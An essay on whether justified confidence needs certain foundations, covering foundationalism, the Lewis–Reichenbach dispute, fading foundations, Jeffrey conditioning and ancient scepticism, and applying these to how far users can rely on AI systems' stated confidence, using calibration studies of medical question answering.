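# Does Justified Confidence Need Certain Foundations? Dogmatism, Scepticism, Reliability and the Stated Confidence of AI Systems

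## What it means for confidence to be justified

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief, asks what entitles a person to believe something and to hold that belief with a particular degree of confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether justified confidence must rest on something certain, or at least on something that needs no further support. They also disagree about whether it is enough for the confidence to come from a source that is right at a suitable rate. The same questions now apply to AI systems, which will give a numerical confidence for almost any answer if a user asks for one.

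Suppose a user asks an AI system whether she can take two drugs together. The system answers that the combination is safe and that it is 90% sure. She cannot see why it gave 90% rather than 70% or 99%, and if she asks, she gets more text from the same system. Cases like this are ordinary. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In the same survey, 56% felt confident that they could tell whether health information from chatbots was true.

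We can ask three questions about the 90%, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Whether the answer is true depends on the drugs, not on the system's manner or the user's trust, but it can be hard to find out. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and compared its warnings with those of UpToDate, a commercial reference tool. ChatGPT-5 flagged a median of six interactions per patient and UpToDate a median of zero. Among the 84 patients for whom UpToDate listed a serious interaction, the two agreed in 55 cases on whether to class it as "major" or "contraindicated". That gives a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ceylan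 and colleagues did not treat UpToDate as the final truth, so their figures measure disagreement between two sources, and some of the errors may be UpToDate's.

A system's stated confidence can be judged by its calibration, which is how well that confidence matches the system's success rate. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which applies the concept to clinical questions, defines a system as well calibrated when, at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals that level, so that nine in ten of its 90% answers are right. A well-calibrated system will therefore be wrong about one in ten of the things it is 90% sure of, and its answer about the user's two drugs may be one of them. A correct answer can also come with a confidence rating that is no guide to accuracy. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac,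 Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) put some 2,500 US medical licensing questions to nine models from 2024 and had each rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100 but got only about 60% of the questions right. GPT-4o also expressed high confidence, but with much more justification, since it got 89% right and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by less than ten points on average.

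Even if the drugs are safe and the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the user knows neither of these things if nobody has ever checked the system. It is not obvious that she may rely on the stated confidence anyway, and it is unclear which facts about the system would entitle her to. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to her situation. It tested eight models on 230 questions about doses of two common painkillers. Qwen2.5-14B answered 53.0% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 54.3%. But a person about to swallow a tablet cares much more about the share of prohibited doses that a model approves, which under the labelling rules was 14.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 48.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

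### Credence and certainty

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.9 that two drugs are safe to take together considers this nine times as likely to be true as false. Credence differs from *stated confidence*, which is the number or phrase a person or system uses to express confidence. A doctor whose credence is 0.7 may tell a nervous patient, "I'm practically sure." When an AI system states its confidence, it is also unclear whether the system has a credence at all.

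At the top of the confidence scale, the word "certain" has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is a state of mind, which *Knowledge and Certainty* (Stanley 2008) calls subjective certainty and defines as having the highest degree of confidence in a claim, or a credence of 1 in the terms used here. The second concerns how good a person's epistemic position is, regardless of how they feel. Moon's *Certainty* separates the two with the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. In that case it is not certain that vaccines are dangerous, even though Fred is certain of it. Conversely, Fred's evidence might put it beyond doubt that some vaccines are safe while he continues to doubt it.

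The second, epistemic kind of certainty is harder to define. A common proposal is that a belief is certain when it could not have been mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) objects that mathematical truths could not have been false, so this definition would count even a lucky guess at one as certain. What rules out error therefore has to be the person's grounds for the belief. Below, "certainty" without qualification means having such grounds, and "feeling certain" means the state of mind.

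Hardly anything about drug interactions, or in ordinary life, is certain in that sense, yet people still distinguish good grounds from bad ones. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a process that has produced true beliefs 90% of the time. On one simple theory, such a process justifies the next belief it produces, even though that belief could be false.

### Having grounds and using them

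*Justification* is what makes it right to hold a belief or a credence when the aim is to get at the truth. Believing that her tablets are safe might comfort the user or save her a trip to the pharmacy, but these benefits don't justify the belief, because they have no bearing on whether the tablets are safe.

A belief can be true without being justified. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) describe a man whose phobia makes him believe there is a poisonous snake under his bed. One night, unknown to him, a snake that has escaped from the zoo is there. His belief is true by accident, and he has no good reason for it. If he had learned that the snake had escaped and how it reached his bedroom, he would have been justified in the same belief.

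Justification also comes in degrees, and for credences the degree is what matters most. Evidence that the combination has harmed about one patient in ten might justify a credence of 0.9 that it will not harm this one, but 0.99 would be too high and 0.5 too low. So a person can be right to think a claim is likely but still have too much or too little confidence in it.

A second distinction is between having good grounds for a belief and basing the belief on them. Epistemologists say that a person has propositional justification when she has the grounds, and doxastic justification (from the Greek for belief) when she also holds the belief because of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two premises that together entail a conclusion. He comes to believe the conclusion through wishful thinking and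 not because of the premises, so his belief is unjustified even though he had an excellent argument for it.

The user could be in Arthur's position if a leaflet in her drawer lists the drug combination as safe but she believes it is safe only because she wants it to be. The system could be in a similar position, since a model may have been trained on all the relevant pharmacology and still produce "90%" for unrelated reasons. Some of the findings of Bentegeac and colleagues suggest this. The stated figures were multiples of five, were above 80, and barely differed between right and wrong answers. Figures that vary so little are unlikely to be based on the details of each question.

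### The regress of reasons

The user thinks the drugs are safe together because the system told her so. Perhaps she believes the system because she has read that it does well in medical examinations. But then she needs a reason to trust that report and a reason to think the examination questions resemble hers, and those reasons need further reasons.

It is hard to deny that one belief can justify another only if it is itself justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who expects a man to die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but whose belief about the cancer is only a hunch. Since a hunch doesn't justify that belief, the prediction isn't justified either.

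A stronger principle adds that one must also be justified in thinking that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. A palm reader who predicts an early death from a short "lifeline" would seem to be guessing if he had no reason to think the two were connected, even if, unknown to everyone, they were. If that is right, the user needs a reason to believe that this system's answers are likely to be correct when it says "90%", and each inference she makes needs a further chain of reasons to support it. Many philosophers think the stronger principle asks too much and rests on confusing being justified with being able to show that one is. Much of the dispute over AI confidence depends on which side is right, because the user can usually see the number but seldom has evidence that it is accurate.

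Ancient sceptics recognised that a chain of reasons can go only three ways. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe it, the person giving reasons can go on for ever, stop at some reason and claim that it supports the rest, or circle back to where he began. Scholars usually credit the scheme to Agrippa, an obscure Greek philosopher of about the first century AD, and it survives in the writings of Sextus Empiricus.

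Each ending has an obvious fault. No one lives long enough to give infinitely many reasons, and an endless chain seems to have no point at which justification could enter it. Stopping looks arbitrary, because if there is a reason to stop at one belief rather than another, that reason continues the chain, and if there is none, any other belief would have served as well. A circle assumes what it should support. Chatbot users reason in a circle when they ask the system the same question again and feel reassured because it repeats its answer. Kousar and colleagues asked every question five times, and GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent of their eight models, matched its own most common answer 93.6% of the time but was correct on 54.8% of the questions.

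Each of the endings has its defenders. Infinitists accept the endless chain and say that a thinker need only be able to give a further reason whenever one is called for. Coherentists say that a belief is justified by fitting into a whole web of beliefs, and that circular support seems vicious only if we assume that support runs in a line. Foundationalism, the most common view in the history of philosophy, holds that the chain stops at a *foundation*, a belief or experience that supports other beliefs without getting its own support from another belief. The classic argument for foundationalism works by ruling out its rivals, but it shows at most that if any belief is justified, then some beliefs are foundations. Someone who says that no belief is justified can accept every step of it.

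The later sections discuss three accounts of justified confidence, which are easiest to tell apart by how each treats this regress.

*Dogmatism* lets the chain stop at experiences or beliefs that justify by themselves, with no prior proof that their source can be trusted. Its plainest examples resemble those that the philosopher James Pryor offers for foundations generally: a person who believes that she has a headache does not seem to need a further belief to back it up. Such a stopping point need not be certain, and later information may overturn it. (Sextus used "dogmatist" for any philosopher who was not a sceptic of his own school; the modern label is narrower and carries no insult.)

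*Scepticism* holds that none of these ways of ending a chain of reasons provides the justification the believer claims to have. Sextus's school concluded that one should suspend judgement. A sceptic about the drug answer would say that the user has no more reason to accept 90% than some other figure, without claiming that the combination is dangerous.

*Reliabilism* also lets the chain stop, but for a different reason. Under Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. The chain ends in processes, such as perception, that take no beliefs as input. The believer does not have to prove that the process is reliable, or even to have thought about it.

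### Inside and outside the thinker's view

Philosophers disagree most sharply about that last feature. *Internalists* hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker, which most of them take to mean what she can discover by reflection. *Externalists* hold that it can also depend on facts she cannot discover that way, such as how often her way of forming beliefs produces true ones.

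Laurence BonJour published the standard test case in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* reproduces it. Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman is not justified, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief has no basis.

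Norman could have a twin whose inner life is exactly the same but whose "clairvoyance" is noise. An internalist has to treat the two men alike, because on reflection each finds only a bare conviction about the President. An externalist can say that Norman is justified and his twin is not, but doesn't have to. Many externalists require more than reliability, and they can agree with BonJour that Norman is not justified.

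An AI system whose stated confidence matches its success rate, but which can give no grounds for that confidence, looks much like Norman. Unlike in Norman's case, though, the drug system produces the number and someone else has to decide what to do with it. An externalist might count the system's 90% as justified because of its success rate, but would still have to explain how a rate the user has never heard of could entitle her to take the tablets. An internalist will ask what grounds she can find on reflection, and so far she has only the number on her screen.

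## Whether probability must rest on something certain

Suppose the user finds the leaflet, and it lists the combination as safe. The leaflet may be out of date, so her grounds are only probable. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a chain of merely probable reasons can support anything unless it rests on a claim that could not be wrong.

### Descartes and his circle

René Descartes gave the most demanding answer in his *Meditations* of 1641. He wanted convictions based on a reason so strong that no stronger reason could shake them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), he compared himself to an architect who digs out sandy topsoil to build on rock. He therefore refused to accept anything open to doubt, just as he would refuse to accept a plain falsehood. To test for doubt, he imagined an evil genius who could make him go wrong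 even in adding two and three. His own existence seemed to survive the test, since he had to exist to doubt it.

That one truth does not support much else. Descartes needed a general rule, so he adopted the rule that whatever he perceives "clearly and distinctly" is true. To defend it, he first derived the existence of a perfect God from premises he perceived clearly and distinctly. Then he argued that such a God would not have given him a mind that cannot help believing falsehoods. He held that most errors are our own fault, because we choose to judge matters we do not understand. But he thought nobody can withhold assent from a clear and distinct perception, so God would be to blame if one were false.

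Antoine Arnauld, one of the book's first readers, pointed out that we are sure God exists only because we clearly perceive it, so it seems we must trust clear perception before we can be sure of God. Philosophers call this problem the Cartesian circle.

Most Descartes scholars think he can escape the charge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their defences into two kinds. Defences of the first kind hold that the evil genius doubt never applied to some basic truths, including the premises of the proof of God, so Descartes could use them without the rule. This makes it hard to explain why the doubt applies to "two and three make five" but not to the premise that a cause contains at least as much reality as its effect. Defences of the second kind hold that the doubt applies to everything, but that Descartes cannot help accepting each clear step while he attends to it, and so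 never uses the rule as a premise. On this reading, the doubt returns as soon as his attention wanders, and it covers the proof that was supposed to remove it. One proposed repair is that with enough meditation God's existence becomes as obvious as the evenness of two, so that a deceiving God is no longer thinkable, but this doesn't help a reader who does not find it that obvious.

Descartes required unshakable first principles and unshakable steps from them to everything else. No leaflet meets that standard, so even a successful defence would leave the user with nothing to rely on. For over twenty years, the American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis defended a more modest view, in which the starting point must be certain but the steps from it need only be probable.

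### Lewis against Reichenbach

Lewis agreed that all our knowledge of nature is only probable, but wrote in 1946 that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." He had already argued in *Mind and the World Order* (1929) that "q is probable" is always shorthand for "q is probable given A". If A is only probable, then "A is probable" is also shorthand, and so on until we reach something certain, which for Lewis meant the data of the senses.

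Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, read the book soon after it came out and wrote to Lewis in July 1930 to object. Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace the dispute through letters and publications to a symposium in December 1951, whose papers appeared the next year. Reichenbach called Lewis's demand "a remnant of rationalism". He thought it came from equating knowledge with certainty, which makes probable knowledge seem tolerable only within a framework of certain knowledge. Lewis replied that probabilities cannot stay up merely by leaning on one another, and that they will all fall unless some can stand alone.

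Lewis also had an arithmetical argument. Suppose A makes q 90% probable, and A is 90% probable. Lewis multiplied the two and got 0.81 for q. If the 90% for A depends on a further claim that is 90% probable, the figure falls to 0.73, and after fifty such factors it is about 0.005. An endless chain would give zero. It is absurd that every claim about nature should have a probability of zero, so Lewis concluded that the chain must stop at a certainty.

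David Hume had reached a similar result in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (book 1, part 4, section 1), published in 1739. He argued that someone who remembers that she sometimes makes mistakes should lower her confidence in a judgement. But she may also be mistaken about how often she makes mistakes, and this lowers it again. Hume thought that each new check reduces her confidence, and that the process must end in "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He did not expect anyone to stop believing things. According to Millican (2024), in *Hume's Sceptical Crisis, and His Second Thoughts*, Hume found our beliefs rationally unsustainable but thought that we are unable to keep up such scepticism, and so hold on to our beliefs through inattention.

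Hume's argument has been poorly received. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a study of this part of the *Treatise*, cites the philosopher David Stove, who thought it one of the worst arguments ever to fool a man of genius. One weakness is that reassessing one's fallibility need not lower one's confidence. If I think I get one sum in ten wrong, my estimate may be too high, and the true rate may be one in twenty.

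Another weakness is Hume's mathematical assumption that any finite quantity reduced without end must shrink to zero. It can stay above zero if the reductions shrink fast enough. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, in which every factor is below 1, never falls below one half. The American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1946 that such products need not shrink to zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that this matters little, because nobody should have multiplied the probabilities in the first place.

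### The missing term

If the probability of q depends on whether A is true, the law of total probability gives it as

P(q) = P(q | A) × P(A) + P(q | not-A) × P(not-A),

where P(q | A) means the probability of q given A. Lewis kept the first product and left out the second, which covers the possibility that A is false and q is true anyway.

Suppose the user has a credence of 0.9 that her leaflet is up to date. She thinks the combination is 95% likely to be safe if the leaflet is up to date and 60% likely if it isn't, since old leaflets are often still right. Lewis's product is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The law adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the case where the leaflet is out of date, so her credence should be 0.915.

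Lewis's product is the probability that q and A are both true. Extended along a chain, it is the probability that every claim in the chain is true, which usually shrinks as the chain grows. But the user can be right about the drugs even if some of her reasons are false. Similarly, when Hume's person checks her own judgement, her conclusion may still be true even if she has reasoned badly. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that an endless series of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form as an endless chain of reasons, so the correction applies to both.

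Bertrand Russell made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book. Reichenbach wrote to him about it in March 1949, and Russell admitted the error three weeks later. Lewis still doubted that an endless regress could settle on any value except zero, even with the second term included, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without answering.

The law of total probability makes P(q) an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely A is to be true or false, so P(q) cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, base their case against Lewis on this fact. If q has some chance of being true when A is true, and some chance when A is false, then its probability is above zero. If the smaller chance is 2% at every link, the probability of q cannot fall below 2%, however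 long the chain is. This does not yet show that an endless chain can give a definite number.

### An endless chain that gives two thirds

In *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) give an example using bacteria, which have only one parent. A daughter is a mutant with probability 0.99 if her mother is a mutant, and 0.02 if her mother is normal. A researcher picks one bacterium from a batch and wants to know how likely it is to be a mutant.

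If m is the probability that the mother is a mutant, the law of total probability gives

0.99 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m) = 0.02 + 0.97 × m.

The researcher does not know m, but it depends on the grandmother in the same way. If g is the probability that the grandmother is a mutant, then m is 0.02 + 0.97 × g. Putting this into the first formula gives

0.02 + 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.97² × g.

Each further generation adds another term, and the unknown probability at the far end gets multiplied by 0.97 once more. As the chain gets longer, that last part shrinks towards nothing. What remains is

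0.02 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.97) = 0.02 / 0.03 = 2/3.

If the mother has a two-thirds chance of being a mutant, the daughter's chance is 0.02 + 0.97 × 2/3, which is also two thirds, and this confirms the answer. So Lewis was wrong, because a chain with no starting point, certain or otherwise, can give its conclusion a definite probability above zero.

Real bacteria have finitely many ancestors, but that is enough for the example. The table compares two researchers, one certain that the first ancestor was a mutant and the other certain that it was normal.

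| Links back to the first ancestor | Probability if it was a mutant | Probability if it was normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.175 | 0.737 |
| 50 | 0.739 | 0.521 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.683 | 0.635 | 0.048 |
| 150 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.010 |

The difference is 0.97 raised to the power of the number of links. After 100 links, complete certainty about the first ancestor, one way or the other, changes the answer by only about 0.05. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". It gives a person listing her reasons a non-arbitrary place to stop, which is where anything further back would make too little difference to matter for her purposes. She need not claim that her last reason is certain or supports itself.

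A longer chain brings the conclusion's probability closer to its final value, which can mean lowering it. In the table, the probability falls as the chain lengthens if the first ancestor was a mutant, and rises if it was normal. Fading therefore does not mean that a longer chain makes the conclusion more probable, although some infinitists have written that a claim is better justified the longer a person's series of reasons for it. The final value is the same even if the claim at the far end is certainly false, so a reason that far back gives the conclusion hardly any support.

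How quickly the influence of the start fades depends on how much difference each link makes. For the bacteria this is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, so the influence takes about a hundred links to fade. In another made-up example, Atkinson and Peijnenburg suppose that a man in Northern Ireland is an Anglican with probability 0.8 if his father was one and 0.1 if his father was not. Each link makes a difference of only 0.7, and after nine links the start makes a difference of less than 0.05. But the start still matters a lot after three links, when the man's probability of being an Anglican is 0.56 if his great-grandfather was one and 0.22 if his great-grandfather was not.

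The user's chain of reasons is more like the Anglican's than the bacterium's. She relies on the leaflet, the leaflet on its publisher, and the publisher perhaps on a clinical trial. In a chain of three or four links, the quality of the trial matters a great deal. Reichenbach advised making a guess, which he called a posit, about the end of the chain and correcting it as evidence comes in. If a census showed that half of the men in the example are Anglicans today, one could work backwards to find that the probability of the great-grandfather being Anglican must have been 0.82.

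### When the regress fails

None of this helps with a chain of strict logical implications. Suppose each claim is certain to be true if the next one is true, and certain to be false if the next one is false. The two conditional probabilities are then 1 and 0, so the difference at each link is 1, and the product of these differences is always 1. The conclusion therefore has the same probability as the starting point, and without a starting point the chain does not determine the conclusion's probability. People who call an endless chain of reasons hopeless usually have this kind of regress in mind, and they are right about it.

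Lewis's prediction also holds if the second term is zero. Suppose normal bacteria never have mutant daughters, and mutant mothers have them with probability 0.99. Each link then multiplies the probability by 0.99 and adds nothing. After 100 links the probability is at most 0.37, and in the limit it is zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that Lewis's reasoning suits some real situations, though they regard Reichenbach's position as the general one. The philosopher Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis was thinking only of cases in which we may ignore the second term, but this reading is generous, because Lewis had two decades to say so and did not.

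The remaining way to fail is for the links to approach strict implications so fast along the chain that the influence of the start never fades completely. A link's shortfall is 1 minus the difference that the link makes. For the bacteria, it is always 0.03. The influence of the start dies out if the shortfalls add up without limit, and some of it survives if they add up to a finite total. Atkinson and Peijnenburg put the boundary roughly at shortfalls that shrink like 1/n, where n counts the links.

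Atkinson and Peijnenburg work out an example of each case. With shortfalls of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the influence of the starting point after n links is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, and the conclusion's probability settles at 3/4 with the conditional probabilities they chose. With shortfalls of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the influence approaches 1/2 instead. The conclusion's probability is then 3/8 plus half the probability of the starting point, so it could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875. If the chain has no starting point, the conclusion's probability is undetermined. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call regresses of this kind "exceptional", because the links must quickly become almost perfect. That seems fair for evidence about medicines or bacteria, but a long mathematical proof comes close to the exceptional kind.

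### Learning from uncertain evidence

Lewis's demand has a counterpart in the usual rule for learning from evidence. Under that rule, a person who learns E changes her credence in a hypothesis H to her old credence in H given E, and E is treated as certain from then on. But much evidence makes a person more confident of E without making her sure of it, as when she glimpses a label in poor light or gets a blurred test result.

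The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not-E) × new P(not-E).

This is the law of total probability again, with the new credences in E and not-E as the weights.

In an old batch, a bacterium and her mother each have a two-thirds chance of being mutants. From the figures above, we can work out that the mother is a mutant with probability 0.99 if the daughter is one, and with probability 0.02 if the daughter is normal. Suppose an inconclusive test raises the researcher's credence that the daughter is a mutant from 0.67 to 0.9. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence that the mother is a mutant becomes 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.893. A conclusive test showing that the daughter is a mutant would have raised it to 0.99. If the test had left her credence about the daughter at two thirds, her credence about the mother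 would not have changed. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that a guess about the ancestor is exactly right, or a perfect posit in Reichenbach's sense, when the probability it implies for the descendant matches our current credence about the descendant.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if the blurred test changes the credence in E without changing the two conditional probabilities, 0.99 and 0.02. The rule also takes the 0.9 as given, so it cannot help a researcher decide whether this particular blur warrants 0.9 or 0.7. Lewis could reply that the researcher is at least certain of how the blur looks to her. Perhaps she is, but she can apply the rule without describing that appearance or being certain of anything about it.

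### Where the conditional probabilities come from

The calculation so far has treated the 0.99 and the 0.02 as exact, but in practice people know such figures only roughly. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show how to carry this imprecision through the calculation. If the 0.99 could be anything from 0.98 to 0.995, and the 0.02 anything from 0.01 to 0.03, the answer could be anything from 0.33 to 0.86. After 150 generations, complete ignorance about the first ancestor makes the researcher's answer uncertain by one percentage point, while these small doubts about the links make it uncertain by more than fifty. So the chain doesn't need a certain foundation, but it depends heavily on the strength of its links, and someone has to find out how strong those are.

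The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objects that this brings the foundation back. The probability of q given p is usually defined as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of p, so we need some unconditional probabilities before we can have any conditional ones. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that this definition is optional, since Rudolf Carnap, Karl Popper and others have taken conditional probabilities as basic. They add that we can also question a conditional probability and support it with a further chain.

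I find the first answer better as mathematics than as a reply to Rescher's worry. Choosing a definition does not establish that the figure is 0.02 rather than 0.2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that researchers get such figures experimentally, by counting how many daughters of normal mothers are mutants. They contrast this with a fairy tale in which a power to turn princes into frogs passes from mother to daughter. The storyteller could use the same two numbers and get exactly two thirds, but she would have no justification for believing the result. So a number can be correctly calculated from its inputs without anyone being entitled to hold it as a credence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also accept that one claim can raise the probability of another without justifying it, since they treat probabilistic support as only one part of justification.

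The foundationalist has a good reply. To measure the 0.02, someone had to look at particular bacteria and judge whether each was a mutant. Those judgements did not come from the chain of ancestors. They look much like the stopping points foundationalists have always believed in, and the argument seems to have replaced one distant foundation with many nearby ones. Atkinson and Peijnenburg anticipate part of this reply. They argue that conditional probabilities differ from traditional foundations because they only describe what to expect *if* something else is true. That is correct about the 0.02, but not about the observations behind it, which are judgements that something *is* so. We could support the observations with further chains, but someone would have to measure the conditional probabilities in those chains too.

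Another foundationalist reply is that the limit of the endless chain, two thirds, can itself serve as the ground. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) reject this in *Grounds and limits*, and they seem right to. The researcher calculates the two thirds from the figures she put in, so it cannot also support those figures.

The foundationalist can therefore keep the claim that some support has to come from outside the chain, but she has to give up Lewis's claim that this support must be certain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say they do not object to a foundationalism that allows for fading and for the empirical role of conditional probabilities. The researcher who counted the mutants may have misread a few slides, which would make the 0.02 less precise but not worthless.

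## Sceptical arguments and graded confidence without certainty

The researcher who counted mutants relied on how each bacterium looked to her. From the third to the first century BC, the Stoics and the philosophers of Plato's Academy argued over whether the way something looks can ever guarantee that it is that way.

### Impressions that could not be false

Much of what we know about the debate comes from Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue of 45 BC in which the Roman general Lucullus defends the possibility of knowledge and Cicero speaks for the sceptics. An *impression*, in this debate, is the way something strikes a person, as when it looks to her as if a horse is standing in a field. The Stoics thought that a wise person could avoid error entirely. Frede explains in *Clear and Distinct Impressions* that they relied on "cognitive" impressions, which by their nature cannot be false.

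Cicero imagines Arcesilaus, the head of the Academy, questioning Zeno, the first Stoic, about the definition of a cognitive impression. Zeno began by saying that a cognitive impression comes from something real and reproduces it exactly. Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a false impression could be just like a true one. Zeno then added that a cognitive impression could not have come from something unreal. Arcesilaus agreed that the definition was right, but argued that no impression satisfies it.

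Lucullus sets out the Academic argument premise by premise:

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
2. Nobody can know anything through a false impression.
3. For every true impression, there could be a false one that nobody could tell from it.
4. If nobody can tell two impressions apart, it cannot be that one gives knowledge and the other does not.
5. So no impression gives knowledge.

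According to Lucullus, everyone accepted steps 2 and 4. An externalist today might reject step 4 and say that a person knows there is a horse if a real horse causes her impression, even if a hallucination would have seemed the same to her. Epicurus rejected step 1. He thought that a single false sense impression would discredit all the others, so he maintained that none are false.

The Stoics rejected step 3, and most of the debate was about that step. The Academics pointed to dreams, madness and identical twins, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) separates into two arguments. Dreams and madness suggest that a false impression can be as vivid as a true one. Twins suggest that even a perfectly accurate impression can lead someone to misidentify the person they are looking at. The Stoics replied that no two things are exactly alike, which may be true but helps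 only someone who can detect the difference.

Antiochus, whose lectures Lucullus is repeating, thought that steps 1 and 3 contradict each other. Step 1 is that some impressions are false, which seems to require telling them from the true ones, and according to step 3 nobody can. But we can know that some impression is false without knowing which one. The sceptics liked the example of a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close by. It cannot be both, so at least one of the impressions is false.

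Step 3 is hard to deny for text on a screen, because a wrong answer about two drugs can have the same wording and the same "90%" as a right one. But the conclusion in step 5 concerns only the demanding Stoic kind of knowledge. Cicero says he would hardly quarrel with a follower of Aristotle who dropped Zeno's last clause and claimed only to have impressions that came from true things.

### Finding a method and finding the truth

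The followers of Pyrrho, a rival sceptical school, had an argument that does not depend on anyone's definition of knowledge. It comes from the second book of Sextus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, and philosophers call it the problem of the criterion:

1. To pick out which claims are true, one first needs a method that one has reason to trust.
2. To have reason to trust a method, one first needs some claims known to be true, so as to test it.
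3. So one can have neither first.
4. So one can have neither at all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* follows the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm in sorting the replies. "Particularists" reject step 1 and start from particular truths, such as that one has hands, then look for methods that deliver them. "Methodists" reject step 2 and start from a method, such as trusting only what the senses support. Chisholm was a particularist. His main argument was that we do know many things, which is what the sceptic doubts, and he admitted that he was begging the question. He thought the sceptic begs the question too, by assuming that neither starting point can stand without the other. That complaint is fair against someone who asserts steps 1 and 2, but less effective against a Pyrrhonist, who borrows both steps from his opponents and asserts nothing.

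Another reply is to accept step 3 but reject the move to step 4. On this view, a person starts with provisional truths and provisional methods, and revises each in light of the other until they fit together. Scientists do something like this when an instrument gives a strange reading and they have to decide whether the instrument or the theory is wrong. But beliefs and methods that fit together can still be wrong, as a small calculation shows.

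Suppose a drug checker and a reference book each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If each were right only 10% of the time, they would still agree on 82%, with both right on 1% and both wrong on 81%. Since the agreement rate is the same in both cases, anyone who is confident that the sources are mostly right must have some other reason to think so.

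The other reason need not be certain. If she knew that the book was right 90% of the time, she could work out from the 82% agreement that the checker was also right 90% of the time. If the book were right only 85% of the time, the same agreement would mean that the checker was right about 96% of the time. So a fallible standard is good enough for testing if one has a fair idea of how fallible it is, though the Pyrrhonist will ask where that estimate came from.

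### Experience that would be the same in a deception

Descartes used his evil genius to look for something certain. Modern sceptics use similar stories for a more damaging purpose, which is to argue that experience does not even make the ordinary world more probable than a deception:

1. A person would have exactly the same experience if an elaborate deception were producing it.
2. If she would have the same experience on either hypothesis, it does not favour one over the other.
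3. She is justified in believing in the ordinary world only if something favours it over the deception, and only experience could do so.
4. So she is not justified in believing in the ordinary world.

Philosophers call this the underdetermination argument, because the experience leaves open which hypothesis is true. No step in it requires certainty. To see what it implies for credences, take the rule for updating on evidence in its odds form, where W is the ordinary world, D the deception and E the experience:

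P(W | E) / P(D | E) = P(W) / P(D) × P(E | W) / P(E | D).

If both hypotheses make the experience equally probable, the last fraction is 1. Someone who started by thinking the ordinary world a thousand times as likely as the deception should still think so afterwards, and someone who started at even odds should stay there.

The sceptic is therefore right that experience cannot shift the odds between these two hypotheses. But this does not show what the odds are. To argue that they are even, or any other figure, the sceptic needs a claim about what odds a person should start with, and that claim needs support just as the believer's does. Also, a deceiver could have produced any experience, so deception in general does not make this particular experience very likely. The fraction is 1 only for a deceiver who copies the ordinary world in every detail, and such a deceiver is less probable at the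 outset than deception in general. How its initial probability compares with that of the ordinary world is an open question.

Bertrand Russell rejected the second half of step 3. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he pointed out that if a cat is seen in one corner of a room and later in another, we can easily explain this by supposing that it walked across while nobody was watching. If the cat consists only of appearances, it is odd that it reappears, and odd that it gets hungry in between. Russell granted that life might be a dream but thought the ordinary world a simpler explanation. The sceptic can ask why simpler explanations should be true more often, and any answer drawn from past cases assumes that those cases happened in an ordinary world.

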